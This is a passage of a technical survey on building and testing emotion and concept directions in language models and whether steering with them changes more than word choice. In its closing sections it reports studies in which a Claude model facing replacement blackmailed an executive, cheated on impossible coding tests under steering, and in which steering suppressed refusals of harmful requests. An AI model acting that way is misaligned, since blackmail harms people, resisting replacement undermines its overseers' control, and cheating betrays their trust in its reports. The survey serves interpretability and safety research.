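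Both methods use information that a seed average lacks. Their activations come from the layer where researchers will use the direction, so they avoid the mismatch between the word tables and the middle layers. The activations also depend on context, so "not" can change what the model computes at "afraid" before anyone takes an average. Researchers can also label texts that express fear without naming it.

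The probe also depends on how activations vary within each group. If activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix C, the best w is proportional to C⁻¹v, which gives less weight to directions in which texts vary for reasons unrelated to fear. Suppose the two averages differ by 1 along one axis and by 0.5 along another, while texts within each group have a standard deviation of 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The contrast-pair direction then points mostly along the first axis, but the probe points almost entirely along the second. Their cosine is 0.52, even though they come from the same texts and labels, so a seed-word direction can't be expected to match both.

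### How many texts a stable direction needs

Scherbakov and colleagues show how much contrast-pair directions vary with the texts used to build them. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as calm and fear. This produced about 2 million stories across five languages and ten genres. The writing model first fixed a setup and then told it twice, once for each side of the pair. The researchers used these stories to build directions in six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

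Directions built from only a few stories could classify new stories, but they varied with which stories were used. With 8 stories per side, the median AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions built from separate sets of that size had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC rose to between 0.985 and 0.997 and the cosine to between 0.91 and 0.93. Directions built from two halves of the full set, with 500 stories per side in each half, had a cosine above 0.99.

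The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier for seed lists, fits these figures well when applied to stories instead of seeds. A cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 at 8 stories implies an r between 0.07 and 0.10 for single stories. From that r, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, which matches what the researchers measured.

An unstable direction can still classify well because most of its error is spread over thousands of dimensions. If two independent estimates have a cosine of 0.43, each has a cosine of about √0.43 = 0.66 with the direction they would settle on. The gap in scores between fearful and neutral texts then shrinks to 66% of its full size, while the spread of scores may stay about the same. If it does, and the settled direction has an AUROC of 0.99, the unstable one would still reach about 0.94.

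This instability limits how well a seed-word direction can agree with a contrast-pair direction, even if both aim at the same thing. If the cosine between two independent seed lists is ρ_d and the cosine between two independent sets of texts is ρ_v, then

measured cosine ≈ underlying cosine × √(ρ_d ρ_v).

Psychologists make the same correction for unreliable questionnaires. Ten fear seeds with r = 0.3 give ρ_d = 0.81. If the comparison direction is built from 8 stories per side, with ρ_v = 0.43, the highest expected cosine is 0.59, and a measured cosine of 0.30 suggests an underlying one of about 0.51. With 500 stories per side, the highest expected cosine rises to about 0.90, and the same measurement suggests an underlying cosine of only about 0.33.

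### What counts as a high cosine

In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Compared with that, a cosine of 0.1 between a seed-word direction and a contrast-pair direction looks very large, at more than six standard deviations above zero.

Random directions are the wrong baseline for judging the cosine between two concept directions, because directions for real concepts aren't random. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 directions, and a cosine of 0.943 with the direction for empathy versus indifference.

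Even 0.163 probably understates how similar unrelated directions are. Which side of a pair counts as positive is partly arbitrary, and swapping the sides flips the sign of the cosine, so positive and negative values partly cancel. Scherbakov and colleagues also report a figure without this problem: the 1,036 directions in one layer of Qwen3-8B have 10.3 "effective modes". By their formula, the average squared cosine between two directions is 1/10.3, so a typical cosine has a size of about 0.31, twenty times the figure for random directions. If a fear direction built from seed words has a cosine of 0.3 with one built from fearful stories, it may be no closer to that direction than to one for an unrelated concept, such as punctuality.

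Much of this similarity comes from a component that runs roughly from good to bad and makes up 23% to 25% of the directions' total squared length. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.6 with this component and share nothing else, their cosine with each other is 0.36. Fear words and frightening stories are both unpleasant, so the comparison also needs contrast-pair directions for anger, disgust and grief. If the seed-word direction for fear is as similar to the contrast-pair direction for anger as to the one for fear, it probably tracks unpleasantness.

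The two directions should also contrast the concept with the same baseline. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that if researchers contrast calm with the average of many emotions, most of them negative, they largely get a direction from unpleasant to pleasant. A fear-minus-background seed direction and a fear-minus-calm contrast-pair direction could therefore have a low cosine similarity even if both track fear.

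The cosine between directions for the same concept built from different sources gives an upper reference point. When one language model wrote the stories for one direction and a different model wrote them for the other, the median cosine was about 0.87, and each direction still classified the other model's stories almost perfectly.

Cosines should not replace a comparison of scores, because two directions with a low cosine can still score texts similarly. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 5 along one axis and 1 along all others. Two directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with that axis, and their remaining components are at right angles to each other. The cosine between the directions is only 0.25, but their scores on the same texts correlate at 0.89.

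### Agreement through shared vocabulary

A high cosine can come from vocabulary alone. Take the earlier collection in which 90% of the fearful texts and 10% of the others contain a fear word. Let c be the average change in the activation when a text expresses fear, and k the average change when it contains a fear word. If the two changes simply add up, the contrast-pair direction is

v = c + 0.9k − 0.1k = c + 0.8k.

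If c and k are equally long and at right angles, a direction that points exactly along k has a cosine of 0.62 with v. That would be higher than every baseline above, even though the direction would detect only words. A perfect fear direction, pointing along c, would have a only slightly higher cosine of 0.78.

Matched stories partly solve this problem. In the median pair from Scherbakov and colleagues, no story contains the name of its own side. But the two sides still differ in vocabulary. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. A classifier that used only counts of words and adjacent word pairs separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986. Removing 107 common function words barely changed the AUROC.

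Vocabulary also helps predict which directions settle fastest. Directions from separate sets of stories agreed more closely when the two sides of a pair differed more in their word frequencies, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65. Egoism versus altruism and truthfulness versus lying were among the slowest 5% to settle and among the hardest pairs for the word-count classifier. A contrast-pair direction may therefore be stable partly because the stories on each side keep using the same words.

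### Masking the telltale words

Scherbakov and colleagues tested how much their directions depend on such words. For each of ten pairs, they found the 30 words that most favoured each side and replaced all 60 with random filler nouns such as "thing" and "place". They then rebuilt the directions in Qwen3-8B from 200 English stories per side.

At layer 21, eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The cosine was 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". When the researchers masked 60 other words instead, every cosine stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the directions seem to capture the concepts and not only their characteristic vocabulary.

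The experiment makes it unlikely that most of these directions depend on a handful of words. A cosine of 0.95 means that only about 10% of the new direction's squared length is orthogonal to the old direction. For "utilitarian push" the share is 39%, so the masked words mattered a good deal there.

Masking sixty words doesn't rule out a wider vocabulary effect. The stories are a few hundred words each, and thousands of other words may still differ slightly in frequency between the two sides. An AUROC of 0.986 corresponds to a gap of about 3.1 standard deviations between the sides. Even if the masked words accounted for half of that gap, a word-count classifier would still reach an AUROC of about 0.86 using the rest. The researchers don't report rerunning the word-count classifier on the masked stories, which would have shown how much of the vocabulary difference remained.

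Masking also leaves the context that made the word likely. In "I'm so thing, I should have told you", a model can still detect the apology from the other words, and may well have predicted "sorry" where "thing" appears. A direction that tracks expected words could therefore be almost unaffected by the masking.

Scherbakov and colleagues base another argument on the part of each layer that processes every position separately. At layer 10, this part counteracts about a third of a small push along the directions for telltale words, but only about a fifth of a push along the concept directions. However, they also find that the effect depends on how much activations vary along a direction. In the middle layers, concept directions behave almost exactly like other directions along which activations vary by the same amount. So the result probably reflects that variation and is weak evidence about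 whether the concept directions depend on words.

The measurements on single tokens are similarly ambiguous. In the early layers, a token's score correlates at up to 0.36 with whether the token itself is a telltale word. By layer 22, the score depends mainly on the words before the token, with a correlation of 0.44. Either a growing understanding of the story or a running tally of telltale words could produce this pattern.

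The directions also found examples of every concept in real web pages and chats. A language model judged the highest-scoring texts and accepted about half. But it was told to count a match in "wording or meaning", so a direction that tracked only a concept's keywords could still pass.

A stricter masking test would keep replacing words until the word-count classifier was close to chance, then check whether a direction built from the masked stories still detected the concept in keyword-free texts. Pairs whose two sides use similar words are also useful, because word counts can't easily separate them. For self-preservation versus selflessness, the classifier reached only 0.62 without function words, so a direction that separated those stories well would have to reflect more than word counts.

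### Detection compared with word counts

If contrast-pair directions and probes are to serve as a reference, they should at least detect concepts much better than word counts do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared twelve detection methods on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. The test texts included "hard negatives", which use a related word in another sense, much like the toddler who is "a little terror at bath time". These are some of the mean results:

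| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Contrast-pair direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature with a matching label | 0.695 |

None of the twelve methods uses rows from a word table, so the results don't show how well a seed-word direction would do. But a contrast-pair direction can be among the best detectors and still beat word counts by less than 0.03. The gap was 0.009 in the later of the two layers tested in the larger model.

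The gap widened when only about 1% of the test texts expressed the concept, as might happen in ordinary use. Contrast-pair directions had F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.79, while word counts had scores of 0.52 to 0.56. This is evidence that the directions capture something more useful than raw counts, which could be the concept or only a family of related words.

The test set also makes the task easier in ways unrelated to the concepts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma models wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a detector could partly succeed by detecting which model wrote the text. GPT-4o mini also wrote the hard negatives, so they are the better test, but the reported AUROC pools both kinds of negatives. If half of the negatives were hard, an overall AUROC of 0.94 could mean 0.99 on the ordinary ones and 0.89 on the hard ones.

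Many of the concepts are close to words. Wu and colleagues took them from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features and note that these labels often describe particular tokens. The paper also describes its scoring of a text in two different ways, once as the highest token score and once as the average over tokens. Taking the highest score would favour directions that respond strongly to a single keyword.

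Trained probes need a further check, because a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can perfectly separate 200 texts under nearly any assignment of labels. Only its results on held-out texts are therefore informative. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang added a check they called control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising which word has which label, so a probe that does nearly as well on the random labels as on real grammatical ones provides little evidence about grammar.

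A version for fear would use ten ordinary words, such as "candle" and "gravel", that are about as frequent as the fear words. Researchers would train a probe to detect texts that contain any of them. If the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on new texts, such word lists are easy to recover from activations, so the same score on texts that name fear is unimpressive.

### Word directions for a middle layer

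Disagreement between the two directions can also be misleading. A seed-word direction comes from one end of the model and a contrast-pair direction usually comes from the middle, so they may be nearly at right angles even if each works well at its own layer.

A recent method translates word directions from the unembedding table to an earlier layer. It is the "Jacobian lens" of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to an activation at layer 20 changes the final activations at the same position and at later ones. For small changes, the effect is approximately a matrix times the change. Averaging these matrices over positions and 1,000 texts gives one matrix J for the layer. If u is the unembedding row for "afraid", then

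u·(Jh) = (Jᵀu)·h,

so Jᵀu is the direction for "afraid" at layer 20. Because the operation is linear, it works on a whole seed-word direction d at once, including its background and any negative weights. The layer-20 version is simply Jᵀd.

The raw row would be the right direction only if J just rescaled activations. Gurnee and colleagues report that their method finds meaningful words in layers where raw rows produce gibberish, although it is also noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

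Comparing the raw and translated directions with the contrast-pair direction helps explain a low cosine. Suppose that at layer 20 the raw direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the contrast-pair direction, the translated one has 0.45, and translated directions for unrelated words have about 0.1. Then the raw direction's cosine was low mainly because the direction came from another layer. If the translated direction instead has a cosine of 0.1, like the unrelated words, the directions from the fear words and the fearful texts probably represent different things.

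Raw rows can sometimes be useful in the middle layers. Scherbakov and colleagues listed the unembedding rows that best matched their contrast-pair directions at about mid-depth. For "instant gratification", the list for Qwen3-8B included "fast", "hurry" and "instantly". The list for Llama 3.1 8B included "fast" and "immediate", but also fragments such as "engo" and "eyh". Such a list shows which of more than 100,000 rows match best, but even the best match may be weak.

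The translated direction has its own bias because it measures how much an activation tends to raise the logits of the fear words, either for the next token or for later ones. The next-word account therefore fits it almost by definition, if "next" includes later words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the words they find are neither echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token. In safety tests, for example, "panic" could surface in the middle layers although the model's output didn't express it. That would be encouraging for a fear direction, but the method ranks the whole vocabulary at every position, so some word always ranks first. Counting how often "panic" surfaces in matched calm texts would make the example more convincing.

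Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the method to models that process images, which allows a test with no keywords in the input. When the model was given a picture of the Canadian flag and the question "Which country does this flag represent?", "Canada" ranked first. This rules out the seed-token account for that case, but the researchers measured the ranking at the last position before the answer, where the model was about to say "Canada". In another example, about a skateboarding move, the correct word "grind" ranked first with the picture and ninth with a blank image, so much of its high rank came from the question alone.

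Measurements inside the part of the model that processes the image avoid this problem, because the question hasn't reached that part yet. There, a photograph of a bicycle tended to give generic words such as "photo" and "image". After Huang and Wang subtracted the average activation over other photographs, "bicycle" ranked much higher.

They also asked how much of a concept its names cover. One set of directions for Canada used only forms of the name, such as "Canadian" and the Chinese word for Canada. The other came from a search for the words that together best reconstructed the activation. It included "maple", which was only 116th in the ordinary ranking but had one of the five largest weights. Sets found by search reconstructed more of the activation, as expected, since the search selects words for reconstruction.

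This suggests that a list of ten names for fear may miss part of what the model represents. Adding "footsteps" and "dark" might recover some of it, but would also move the direction away from the concept and towards the topics that fear usually appears with.

### Comparisons that set the words against the concept

The most direct comparison uses only fearful texts without fear words and texts that contain fear words but are not fearful. The AUROC for ranking the fearful texts higher is near 1 if a direction tracks fear and near 0 if it tracks the keywords. Agreement between the seed-word and contrast-pair directions on these texts is therefore much more informative than agreement on a whole collection, where fear and fear words usually occur together.

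One can also estimate c and k separately by using all four groups of the two-by-two design to calculate the concept effect (c) and the keyword effect (k) from mean activations instead of scores. The averages should leave out the seed tokens, since k would otherwise contain the seeds' own vectors. A seed-word direction with a cosine of 0.5 with k and 0.1 with c is probably a lexical proxy, even if it closely matches the ordinary contrast-pair direction.

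*Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* proposes a more general method, called CARE, for concepts that are mixed up with their context. It splits a concept into one direction shared across several environments and others specific to each. The paper reports robust results for both measuring and changing the concept in tests on subject–verb agreement and harmful prompts, using data where the label correlated with the context to varying degrees. Text with fear words and text without them could serve as two environments, and the shared direction would be a better reference than an ordinary contrast-pair direction.

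Another option is to split an existing contrast-pair direction into a part that the seed words can account for and a part that they can't. Put the centred seed vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix B. The matrix P = BB⁺, where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B, then projects any vector onto the span of the seeds, meaning all the vectors that weighted sums of the seeds can produce. Huang and Wang use the same projection to exchange one concept for another. The two parts of v are

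v_in = Pv and v_out = v − Pv.

Ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions would capture about 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of the squared length of v. Directions for ten unrelated words make a better baseline, because real directions are more similar to each other than random ones are.

The sizes of the two parts matter less than what each can detect. Here is an invented result, in which the full direction looks good on keyword-free texts but also responds to keywords:

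| Direction | Fearful, keyword-free texts against neutral twins | Fearless texts with fear words against neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| v_in | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| v_out | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The numbers are AUROCs. A direction that tracks fear should score near 1 in the middle column and near 0.5 in the last. In this example, the span of the seed words accounts for nearly all of the response to keywords and almost none of the ability to detect fear without them. v_in is already the mixture of the same ten words that best matches the labelled texts, so reweighting them probably wouldn't help. If v_in scored 0.85 in the middle column, the seed words would contain much of what fearful texts have in common, and a poor seed-word direction might need only different weights.

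The seed vectors have to suit the layer, such as Jᵀu or the activations of the words themselves. With raw rows from the embedding table, P might remove almost nothing relevant at layer 20, and v_out would still respond to keywords. Even a clean split applies only to the ten seeds. "Trembling" and "nightmare" may lie largely outside their span, so a v_out that detects fear in text without the keywords could still be responding to related words. Repeating the split with a few hundred fear-related words would test this, but a span that large may also contain part of the concept. Removing the span of a few hundred unrelated words, matched in frequency, would show how much of any loss in detection comes from removing so many dimensions.

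## Does steering change more than word choice?

The tests so far score existing texts, whereas steering uses the direction to influence new text. Adding a direction made from fear words can raise the probability of those words through simple arithmetic, whatever the direction represents. So if adding it makes the model write about frightened people, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the direction represents fear.

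### Why the seed words appear

As shown earlier, adding αd to the final activation raises a word's logit by α(u·d), where u is the word's unembedding row.

Suppose the rows for nine seed words have length one and are at right angles to each other. Their sum has length 3, so d is the sum divided by 3, and each seed's row has a dot product of 1/3 with d. With α = 6, each seed's logit rises by 2, which multiplies the odds of the model choosing a seed rather than an unaffected word by e², or about 7.4. This calculation doesn't require the seeds to share a concept, so nine unrelated words, including "Tuesday", "gravel" and "omelette", would give the same result.

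If the nine seed words together have a 1% chance of coming next without steering, steering raises that chance to about 7% at α = 6, 36% at α = 12 and 80% at α = 18. At α = 18, the text is mostly a list of seed words.

Counting only fear words that aren't seeds doesn't solve the problem, because steering also raises their odds directly. In the earlier example of ten fear seeds with cosine 0.3 between every pair, each seed has cosine 0.61 with the direction, and a non-seed word with cosine 0.3 to every seed has 0.49. If all the rows have length one, steering with α = 6 multiplies a seed's odds by about 38 and the other word's by about 19.

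Adding the direction at a middle layer doesn't avoid this effect. The residual stream is a running total, so a vector added at layer 20 remains in the final total unless later layers cancel it. A direction from the unembedding table therefore gives its seed words a direct bonus at whichever layer it is added. A direction from the embedding table does the same if the model uses one matrix for both tables. If the tables are separate, the bonus may be small or may go to other words.

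A fixed bonus can also look sensitive to context. Suppose "terrified" has odds of 1 to 2 in a ghost story and 1 to a million in a recipe. Multiplying both odds by 7.4 gives the word a 79% chance in the ghost story and less than one in 100,000 in the recipe. The steered model would often use the word in the ghost story and almost never in the recipe, although the bonus is the same in both.

Finally, the model's earlier output affects what it writes next. If the first sentence contains "terrified", even an unsteered model would probably continue with a pounding heart and a locked door. Steering that only makes one word more likely can therefore produce a whole frightening scene, including sentences without any fear words.

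In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse steering in an idealised model where a concept is a set of tokens, so steering towards a concept is only steering towards its words. They predict that as steering strength increases, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall, and they report that experiments on eleven language models support their predictions. Steering towards fear should therefore make fear words more probable even if "fear" were only a word list.

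The formula above explains the peak. As α grows, a word's probability rises only while its dot product with d exceeds the probability-weighted average over all words. That average increases as the seeds become more likely. In the nine-seed example, a related word with a dot product of 0.2 becomes more likely until α reaches about 15, when the seeds have about 60% of the probability, and less likely after that. The same direction can therefore produce varied fear vocabulary at one strength and only repeat the seed words at a higher one.

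### A direct test of the embedding table

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with a baseline that steers Llama 3.1 8B using rows from its embedding table. The steering was meant to shift a sentence from a source word to a target word, such as from "treasury" to "bank" or "shame" to "guilt". The baseline vector is the target word's row minus the source word's row, so it is a seed-word direction with one positive and one negative seed.

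Wang and colleagues built their own vector from a guessing game in which the clues "money, finance, teller, account" point to "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" point to "treasury". They took the difference between the model's activations after each kind of list and averaged it over about 130 pairs. Neither answer appears in the clues, so the vector comes from context. They gave both vectors the same length and added each to the model's activations at layer 11.

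Wang and colleagues tested 15 target nouns on unfinished sentences, with 50 sentences of each kind per noun. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each completion from 0 to 2 for its shift towards the target. They measured damage to the text by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probabilities to the text's tokens.

| Sentence evokes | Score, embedding rows | Score, clue lists | Perplexity rise, embedding rows | Perplexity rise, clue lists |
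|---|---|---|---|---|
| the target word | 0.43 | 1.28 | 2.17 | 0.19 |
| the source word | 0.21 | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.13 |
| neither | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.42 | 0.08 |

The embedding rows steered about a third as well and did more than ten times the damage. They also damaged the unrelated sentences, where a good vector should have almost no effect.

The first row is less informative than it looks, because the unsteered model already often wrote "bank" on sentences that evoke it. Wang and colleagues kept only sentences that the unsteered model completed with the intended word in at least three of five attempts. The second row is a better test because the unsteered model tends to write the source word there. On those sentences, the embedding rows scored 0.21, slightly below their 0.24 on unrelated sentences, so they show no sign of working better on relevant sentences.

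The unsteered model continued "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury for safekeeping". Steering with the embedding rows produced "bank of the river, away from the rising flood", which uses the word "bank" but not in its intended financial sense, as one would expect if the direction were a lexical proxy. In another example, the embedding-row baseline was supposed to exchange "guilt" and "shame" but used both, writing that a woman felt "guilt, yet the shame still lingered in her chest".

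These results are evidence against using raw embedding rows as steering vectors, but they are less informative about a ten-word fear direction. With "bank" as the only positive seed, the vector keeps everything peculiar to that word, including its connection with rivers. Averaging ten fear words would shrink what is peculiar to each. Wang and colleagues averaged five source words, which raised the score only from 0.43 to 0.47, but they still used only one word on the positive side.

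They also chose the layer and strength to suit the clue-list vector. They report tuning the embedding rows separately and finding poor steering at every setting, so that choice probably doesn't explain why the rows steer worse. A mismatch between layers might explain it, since the rows come from the bottom of the model. Translating output rows to layer 11 with the Jacobian method described earlier would test this.

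The outcome this experiment measures is also close to word choice. Replacing "treasury" with "bank" changes a word, even when the new sentence makes sense. A high score would show that a vector can make a model use a word in the right sense, which is a smaller effect than changing what a character feels or does.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues applied the clue method to behaviour. They built a vector by contrasting clues for "refusal" with clues for "comply", "explain" and "roleplay". On harmful requests, the vector raised the judged refusal score from 0.46 to 1.66 out of 2. A vector built from words may therefore be enough to change behaviour if the model first processes those words in context. But refusals tend to use the same few words, so the vector could still just be making words like "can't" and "sorry" more likely.

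### Counting concept words in steered text

Scherbakov and colleagues also steered with the contrast-pair directions they had built from stories. They used 24 neutral prompts for each of 1,035 pairs of opposites and added the direction at every token of the reply. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The harmonic mean of these scores ranged from 1.18 to 1.27 across three models, each at its best setting.

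Steering raised the share of concept words from 1.87% to 3.99%. The correlation between that rise and steering quality was 0.36, so a linear fit to the rise would account for only about 13% of the variation in quality.

The low correlation between concept-word count and steering quality is some evidence that steering does more than insert words. This evidence is weaker than it looks because steering quality includes relevance and fluency. A direction that fills the reply with fear words would greatly increase the count but lower both scores, so the correlation could be low even if the judge's concept score depended entirely on vocabulary. Correlating the word count with the concept score alone would be more informative, as would comparing concept scores between replies with the same number of concept words.

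A reply can also contain none of a concept's keywords and still not express the concept. When Gemma 2 9B was steered towards fear and away from calm and asked for a post about whether Mondays are good or bad, it wrote, "Mondays are the enemy of all fun. Get back to work!" The post has no fear words, and most readers would call it irritated rather than afraid. Steering may have pushed the model towards unpleasantness in general.

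### Emotion vectors that change behaviour

The strongest evidence that steering can change more than vocabulary comes from Anthropic, though it concerns directions built from stories rather than seed words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the story-averaging method that Hollowell replicated in Gemma, and removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral transcripts vary.

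These vectors also promote emotion words. When Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied the "afraid" vector by the unembedding table, the top tokens were "panic", "trem", "terror", "paran" and "Terror". Steering with this vector would therefore tend to raise the logits of those tokens, as steering with a seed-word direction does for its own keywords.

To check that the vectors detect more than words, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. The vectors generally responded most to the situations meant to evoke them. Another test varied only the dose in a message from a user who has taken the painkiller Tylenol, feels great and wants more. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector's score rose and the "calm" vector's fell. Early layers showed no systematic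 difference between safe and dangerous doses, but the gap grew in later layers. A count of fear words can't explain these changes, because only the number differed between prompts.

Scherbakov and colleagues repeated the Tylenol test in three open models, adding ibuprofen, cough syrup and, as a harmless control, the number of steps walked. The directions they show rise with the drug doses but barely with the steps. However, for each model they chose the two directions, out of 1,036, where this difference was largest. The result shows that some directions behave this way, but the single random direction plotted beside them isn't a fair comparison for directions selected like this.

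Both studies measured these scores just before the model's reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that scores at that point correlated at 0.87 with the average scores over the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The "afraid" vector may therefore partly reflect the worried answer the model is about to write, so the next-word account remains possible.

Their steering experiment on preferences is harder to explain by word choice. They asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Then they steered at the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered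 them by 303. Against an unsteered activity with the same original rating, a steered activity would be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one, instead of 50%.

The answer was either "A" or "B", so producing an emotion word could not count as success. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered at positions before the one where the model answers, so the added vector could affect the answer's logits only indirectly, through what attention carried forward.

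A purely lexical direction might still pass this test. Steering the tokens of "format data into tables" with a vector for "blissful" may work like writing "blissfully format data into tables" in the prompt. Inserting the word and measuring how far the ratings move would test this. The results also don't establish that each vector represents a distinct emotion. Across the 35 vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues tried, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's score had predicted preference, and a single axis from good to bad could produce most of that pattern.

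Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that steering also affects more complex behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering with "desperate" raised that rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering with "anger" also raised it, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage. Simply making angry words more likely wouldn't obviously cause that change of plan.

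The other test used programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Steering with "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and steering with "calm" made it cheat less. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the extra cheating came with capitalised outbursts. When they added "desperate", cheating rose by about as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning read as composed, with no visible emotion.

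Those composed cases are the best evidence here that steering changes more than word choice, because the behaviour changed even though the emotional vocabulary didn't appear. A count of how many runs fit this pattern would make the evidence stronger. It would also help to test whether the effect remains when the model can't write words such as "urgent", which is among the top tokens for the "desperate" vector but needn't sound emotional in a programming task.

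*Gemotions*, a replication of the blackmail test in Gemma 4 31B, found a much smaller effect. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. These rates are in the expected order. But if each figure came from 100 runs, the 4-point drop from adding "calm" would be less than one standard error of the difference. The 86% baseline also leaves little room for an increase.

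### A rival explanation through a few words

Emotion steering can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests, and word choice is a plausible explanation for this effect. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built contrast-pair directions for 27 emotions from labelled online comments, then used them to derive two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards high arousal cut its refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87% to 5%. Steering towards low arousal increased refusals on other sets of prompts, and random directions had almost no effect.

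It isn't obvious why a calmer model should refuse more. Sun and colleagues propose that steering changes the probabilities of a few words that begin refusals or compliant answers, and that the rest of the reply follows from those words. They call this "lexical mediation". In their data, "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of refusals and in no compliant replies, while "Here" began 19.1% of compliant replies.

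They tested this by freezing the logits of 21 such tokens. They recorded each token's logit at the first position of the reply and kept it at that value for every later position, so the model could no longer raise or lower it while writing. For comparison, they did the same with 21 random tokens.

| | Nothing frozen | 21 random tokens frozen | 21 refusal and compliance tokens frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
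| Refusals without steering | 86.5% | 86.5% | 26.0% |
| Refusals with low-arousal steering | 90.0% | 90.0% | 44.0% |

These words clearly matter to refusal, but the control is too weak. Most tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 would hardly ever appear in a reply, so freezing them should change nothing. Freezing 21 common words such as "to" and "you" would show how much of the drop comes from disrupting the writing itself.

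The table doesn't support Sun and colleagues' further conclusion that the steering effect collapses when these tokens are frozen. Steering added 3.5 points to the refusal rate with nothing frozen and 18 points with the tokens frozen. The first figure may be small because refusals were already close to their maximum, but the effect also grows from 0.34 to 0.80 on the log-odds scale, which allows for that. If Sun and colleagues recorded the frozen values with steering on, these tokens could still account for the 18 points, because the frozen logits would include the boost from steering. If they recorded them with steering off, the 18 points must come from other words or from something other than word choice.

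In their measurements of the unembedding table, the rows for refusal tokens average −0.007 along the arousal axis, and those for compliance tokens average about 0. Adding the axis at strength 0.30 in each of Llama's 32 layers makes a total of 9.6. Taken at face value, that gives compliance tokens a direct advantage of 9.6 × 0.007, or about 0.07, before the final rescaling. The log-odds between the two groups moved by 5.63, so most of the shift must come from how the later layers respond to the added vector. Those layers might change the model's assessment of the request, or they might only make the token "Here" more likely.

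Another of their experiments fits lexical mediation less well. On multiple-choice questions about politics, the model agreed with the user's stated opinion 78% of the time. Low-arousal steering reduced this to 61%, and high-arousal steering increased it to 84%. Making "Here" or "can't" more likely doesn't explain which option the model picks, unless the answer that matches the user's view usually has the same label. Sun and colleagues say other mechanisms may be at work.

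Lexical mediation is a particular risk for a fear direction, because "afraid" is a seed word and "I'm afraid I can't help with that" is a polite refusal. Making the word "afraid" more likely would itself increase refusals, so an increase under fear steering would not show that a frightened model is more cautious.

### Vectors that work but carry the format

A vector can reliably change a model's output and still depend on the surface form of the texts it came from. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) shows this for "function vectors", which make a model perform a task such as giving a word's opposite. To build one, researchers show the model several examples of the task, then add up the outputs of the attention heads that most influence whether it gives the right answer.

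Opiełka and colleagues built such vectors for seven relations, including opposites and synonyms, in three formats: English questions, questions in another language, and English multiple choice. Vectors built for the same relation in different formats were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even when they were built for different relations.

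They then steered the model on prompts that mixed two tasks: giving opposites and translating into French. For the word "salty", the unsteered model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when they added a vector for "opposite".

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
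| French questions | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The French pieces are apparently the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. Answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with the bracket. The function vectors had large effects in every row, but in the last row the effect was on punctuation.

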